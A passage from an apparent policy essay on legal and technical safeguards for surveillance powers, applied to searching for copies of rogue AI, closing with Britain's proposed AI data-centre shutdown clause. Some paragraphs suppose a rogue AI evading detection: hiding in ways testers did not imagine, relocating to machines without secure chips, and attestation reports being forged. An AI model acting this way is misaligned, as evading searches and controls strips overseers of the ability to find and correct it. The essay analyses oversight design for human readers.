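Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said a warrant requirement would amount to a ban in practice. Agents often search early in an investigation, before they have enough evidence to persuade a judge, and sometimes they are trying to warn a victim. The 2025 figures give this argument limited support. The FBI ran 786 of the search terms, about 11 per cent, mainly to protect the person concerned, who could often have consented to the search. More than half of all the terms concerned someone the FBI was already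 investigating. Agents may have had enough evidence for a warrant in some of those cases, but the FBI can open an investigation with much less evidence than a warrant requires.

In December 2024 a federal judge in Brooklyn ruled that the FBI should have had a warrant to search for information about Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident. Agents had arrested him in 2011 as he tried to travel to Pakistan to join a militant group. The judge still let prosecutors keep the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

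Judges also depend on the government to give them accurate and complete information. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, all of which the surveillance court had approved. The 2024 act requires the government to certify that its applications are accurate and include evidence in the target's favour, but the court still usually hears only from the government.

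A judge could approve searches of particular machines for rogue AI, as in the FBI's operations against malware. A judge would find it much harder to assess a request to scan every customer of a cloud company, because there would be no evidence about individual customers.

### Purpose limits

A purpose limit lets an agency collect data for one use and forbids other uses. The 2024 ban on searching Section 702 data solely for evidence of crime is one example. It has exceptions for threats to life and for legal duties, such as finding evidence that prosecutors must give to a defendant. The FBI used the legal-duty exception 17 times in 2023, 113 times in 2024 and 1,081 times in 2025. These searches may help defendants, and ODNI says the number varies with the court cases under way, so the rise isn't evidence of abuse. But the use of an exception can grow quickly without any change in the law.

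A legal limit on how a government uses data is stronger than a promise. Singapore's government told people that data from its TraceTogether app would be used only to trace COVID-19 contacts. In January 2021 it admitted that police could obtain the data under ordinary criminal law and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then passed a law allowing police to obtain the data only when investigating seven kinds of serious crime.

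Since 2005, Germany has charged lorries for using motorways through a system that records where they travel. From the start, the toll law has forbidden any other use of the data, even in a murder investigation. The interior minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, wanted to give police access in 2005, but the ban stayed in place.

Parliament could still repeal the German ban, just as Congress widened Section 702 in 2024. A purpose limit therefore works best if the agency also deletes data quickly, because a later legislature can't allow new uses of records that no longer exist. A system for finding rogue AI could delete network records after a few weeks unless they matched a suspected copy of the AI, although this would make it harder to trace an AI that spread slowly.

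### Independent oversight

An outside body can examine secret files and tell the public whether a power is useful and whether officials follow the rules. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did this in 2014 for Section 702 and the bulk phone-records programme. But the board can only make recommendations. In September 2023 it recommended, by three votes to two, that a court review the FBI's searches for information about Americans, and Congress didn't adopt this.

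The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democrats, the same members who had voted for court review. That left one Republican and no quorum. There is no evidence that he removed them because of the vote, and he also removed Democrats from other independent bodies. Two of the three sued. A judge ruled in May that their removal was unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July.

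Without a quorum the board can't start new investigations, though its staff can continue existing work. In September 2025 it published a report on whether intelligence agencies had updated their procedures to comply with a 2022 order on privacy. According to ODNI, the report found that they had. Reviewing written procedures is useful, but it doesn't show whether agency staff follow them.

The board had also lacked a quorum for most of 2017 and 2018, when nobody filled its empty seats. A legislature could protect an overseer by making the surveillance power it oversees depend on its ability to function. For example, agencies might lose the right to add new targets if the board had no quorum for 90 days. The president would then have a reason to keep the board working.

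Overseers also depend on what agencies tell them. In 2019 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, admitted to its inspectors that it had kept some intercepted data without the protections the law required. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that this had gone on since at least late 2014. For part of that time, judges approved MI5's warrants without knowing about the problem. Inspectors would be harder to mislead if they could read an agency's search logs directly.

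### Public statistics

Regularly published statistics let outsiders notice when an agency starts using a power more. The FBI's search totals gave Congress a reason to tighten the rules. The law at the time exempted the FBI from reporting those totals, and they came out only because the director of national intelligence chose to publish them.

A total can also mislead. When the NSA mentions an American in a report, it usually hides the name, but other agencies can ask to see it. The NSA revealed 12,873 American identities in this way in 2024 and 24,487 in 2025. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report on foreign hackers trying to break into American infrastructure.

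An agency looking for rogue AI could publish how many machines it flagged, how many it searched and how many held a copy of the AI. If only one flag in a thousand was correct, as in the earlier example of cloud accounts, the public would see how much intrusion each discovery required. Independent auditors would have to check a sample, because the agency would decide what counted as a copy.

### Exit criteria

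An exit criterion is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, at which a power must end. Unlike a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date, it depends on what happens to the threat or to the power's results. The conditions that Congress set for lifting sanctions on South Africa worked because the South African government could meet them by changing its policies.

In 2003 the British government published a list of security measures it would remove from Northern Ireland if paramilitary groups gave up violence. The IRA ended its armed campaign in July 2005, and within days Britain announced a two-year timetable for removing them. An international commission reported on whether the paramilitaries were keeping their word. The army took down its watchtowers and ended its 38-year operation in July 2007.

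Even then, Parliament kept some exceptional powers. A 2007 law still allows trials without a jury in certain cases, because paramilitaries might intimidate jurors. That provision expires every two years unless Parliament renews it, and Parliament has renewed it each time.

A rogue AI population couldn't make a credible promise to stop, so an exit criterion would have to depend on searches. Two years without finding a copy would mean little if the searchers were bad at finding them. Independent testers could measure this by hiding harmless programs that behave like rogue AI:

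1. The testers hide 300 programs on machines of different kinds, without telling the searchers where.
2. If the searchers find all 300, the true miss rate is probably below 1 per cent. With a miss rate of 1 per cent, the chance of finding all of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.
3. If the searchers then find no real copies in several complete searches, the testers have good evidence that few or none remain.

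The weak point is that the test programs may not resemble a real AI. A capable system might hide in ways the testers hadn't imagined, and every search would then miss it for the same reason. Testers could reduce this problem by asking other AI systems to hide the test programs.

The count of rogue AI copies might never reach zero, even if the remaining copies were harmless. Rather than wait for zero, legislators could end the most intrusive measures first. For example, searches of home computers might stop once investigators found fewer than 100 copies in a year, while checks on large data centres continued.

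A power could also end for lack of usefulness, if independent reviewers found that it had not been necessary for any removal in three years. This test would end a programme like the later version of phone-records collection, which gave the FBI almost no new information. Officials could object that the power had deterred attacks, but that argument is weaker when the target is software that may not detect the surveillance. Under each criterion, the power should lapse automatically once the condition is met, as it would under a sunset clause.

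### Technical limits on what inspectors can see

Legal limits work only if officials obey them. Technical limits can keep inspectors from seeing any private data while still letting them check that a computer is following a rule.

Hardware attestation is a way for a chip to report what software a machine is running:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and publishes a matching key for checking its signatures.
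2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software. Any change to the software would produce a different fingerprint.
3. An inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it together with the fingerprint, so nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.
4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.

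The inspector learns which software is running but sees none of the customer's data. Companies already sell this feature, including Nvidia in its H100 chip, and cloud customers use it to check that nobody has tampered with a rented machine. But in 2025 researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors, which let them forge the reports of what software was running. The attack required physical access to the servers, which a government hiding chips from a rival would have. A rogue AI that had broken into somebody else's server would need a human helper.

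In attestation, a fingerprint of approved software also doesn't show what someone is using the software for. A rogue AI running on the same standard program as a legitimate model would have the same fingerprint, unless the fingerprint also covered the model's weights.

Delay-based location checks, which time a chip's signed replies, reveal even less about the owner. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer, because the signal can't be made to travel faster. A busy network also slows replies, so a chip next door may look as if it could be hundreds of kilometres away. The check can expose smuggling but can't detect a rogue AI on a chip that never moved.

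The most private method is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A company could publish a fingerprint of its model and later prove that an answer came from that model, without showing an inspector the weights or the customer's question. In 2024 researchers at the University of Waterloo produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Running the model takes only seconds, so proving everything a data centre does would be far too slow.

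Inspectors could check random samples instead. If 1 per cent of a data centre's work is undeclared, 300 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If a rogue AI accounts for only 0.01 per cent of the work, the same 300 checks have about a 3 per cent chance, and reaching 95 per cent would take about 30,000 checks. Sampling is therefore much better at finding a large secret training run than a few copies of a rogue AI.

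| Method | What the inspector learns | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Which software is running | On sale, but vulnerable to physical attacks |
| Delay-based location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Early versions, mostly optional |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That declared work used a declared model | Works in research on smaller models; too slow for routine use |
| Random checks by a sealed machine | Whether sampled work matches what the owner declared | Mostly at the design stage |

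Governments are only beginning to work on verifying claims about AI systems. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament that the government would "explore" how the country's hardware expertise could help.

These methods also work only on machines that take part. An honest operator can use them to show that its data centre is following the rules, but a rogue AI could move to an old computer with no secure chip. A government could respond by requiring every computer to run approved software, which would keep people's data private but give officials control over what software people may run.

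### Britain's proposed shutdown power

A clause proposed in Britain in 2026 shows how several of these safeguards might work together in a law on AI emergencies. Sobel (2026), in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, set out "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. Alex Sobel is a Labour MP, and eleven other MPs supported the clause, including two Conservatives. It would have let the government make regulations that worked as follows:

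1. A minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system in a data centre has helped to compromise an important network, and that this could well lead to a catastrophe. Large-scale disruption of essential services would count, as would severe, large-scale harm to human life.
2. The minister can then order the AI system or the whole data centre to shut down.
3. Within seven days, the minister must explain the order to Parliament and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in both houses.
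4. Before the data centre can reopen, its operator must report on the incident and take steps to prevent another.

A power to switch off data centres would intrude less on privacy than most monitoring, because using it doesn't require reading private data. The main harm would be to people who rely on the data centre. In the Hansard debate *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel quoted the government's view that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation".

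The table compares the clause with the safeguards above.

| Safeguard | What the clause provides | What could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | None before a shutdown | A judge's confirmation within a few days |
| Purpose limit | A definition of an emergency | A requirement to try milder measures first |
| Oversight | A report to Parliament within seven days, and some recourse to the High Court | A vote in Parliament on whether the shutdown should continue |
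| Public statistics | A report on threats every six months, written by the minister | A report by an independent body, including drills and false alarms |
| Exit criterion | None, and no expiry date | An expiry date, with conditions for ending the power sooner |
| Technical limit | Equipment designed for shutdown | Independent tests that nobody else can trigger it |

The seven-day report is a real safeguard because a minister would have to defend the decision in public while people still remembered it. But the clause sets no maximum length for a shutdown, and the debate wouldn't have to end in a vote.

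The clause's right to go to the High Court applies only to a separate set of enforcement powers, which cover operators who break the rules on equipment and drills or seem about to. The court could cancel the minister's requirements or order compensation. An operator who objected to the shutdown order itself would probably have to use judicial review, the ordinary way to challenge a minister's decision. The clause gives customers who lose their service no specific right to go to court.

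The enforcement powers are meant for catastrophes but could also be used to enforce routine compliance. Data centres used for AI would have to install shutdown equipment, set up secure communication channels and hold regular exercises. The regulations could let the minister close premises on a reasonable belief that an operator was about to break one of these rules.

With no expiry date, the equipment and drills would continue indefinitely. Every six months the minister would have to report to Parliament on the causes and possible causes of AI emergencies, including AI that could escape human control. The same minister would therefore hold the power and describe the danger that justified it. The clause doesn't require a review of whether the power is still necessary. Under another amendment in the same debate, technical data on incidents involving AI would have gone to the government's AI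 Security Institute within 72 hours, providing a second source of evidence.

The clause might not cover a rogue AI, because it applies to AI systems that someone has made available to many people in Britain or to essential services. A copy running secretly on a rented server might not meet that definition, although a court could read the definition more broadly if the copy came from a widely used model.

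The Commons debated the clause on 16 June but did not add it to the bill. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords were calling for an AI "kill switch" by early September. The government rejected the proposal that month, but on 12 October Narayan said it was considering other ways for the bill to deal with loss of control, such as identifying and reporting near misses.

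A week later the government proposed its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it was meant to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details to follow in secondary legislation after consultation. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article for the opinion site UnHerd, Smith (2026) says it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, with sanctions for those that refuse.

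If that description is right, the government turned down an emergency power and asked for a standing one. Inspection is less drastic than shutdown and could help prevent an emergency, but officials could use it at any time, so it needs better oversight and stricter limits on what it can be used for. Smith also objects that the government introduced the amendment at the last main stage for changes, which left about one day for serious debate. The consultation gives companies and the public another chance to comment, though Parliament can usually only accept or reject secondary legislation, not amend it.

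The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later.
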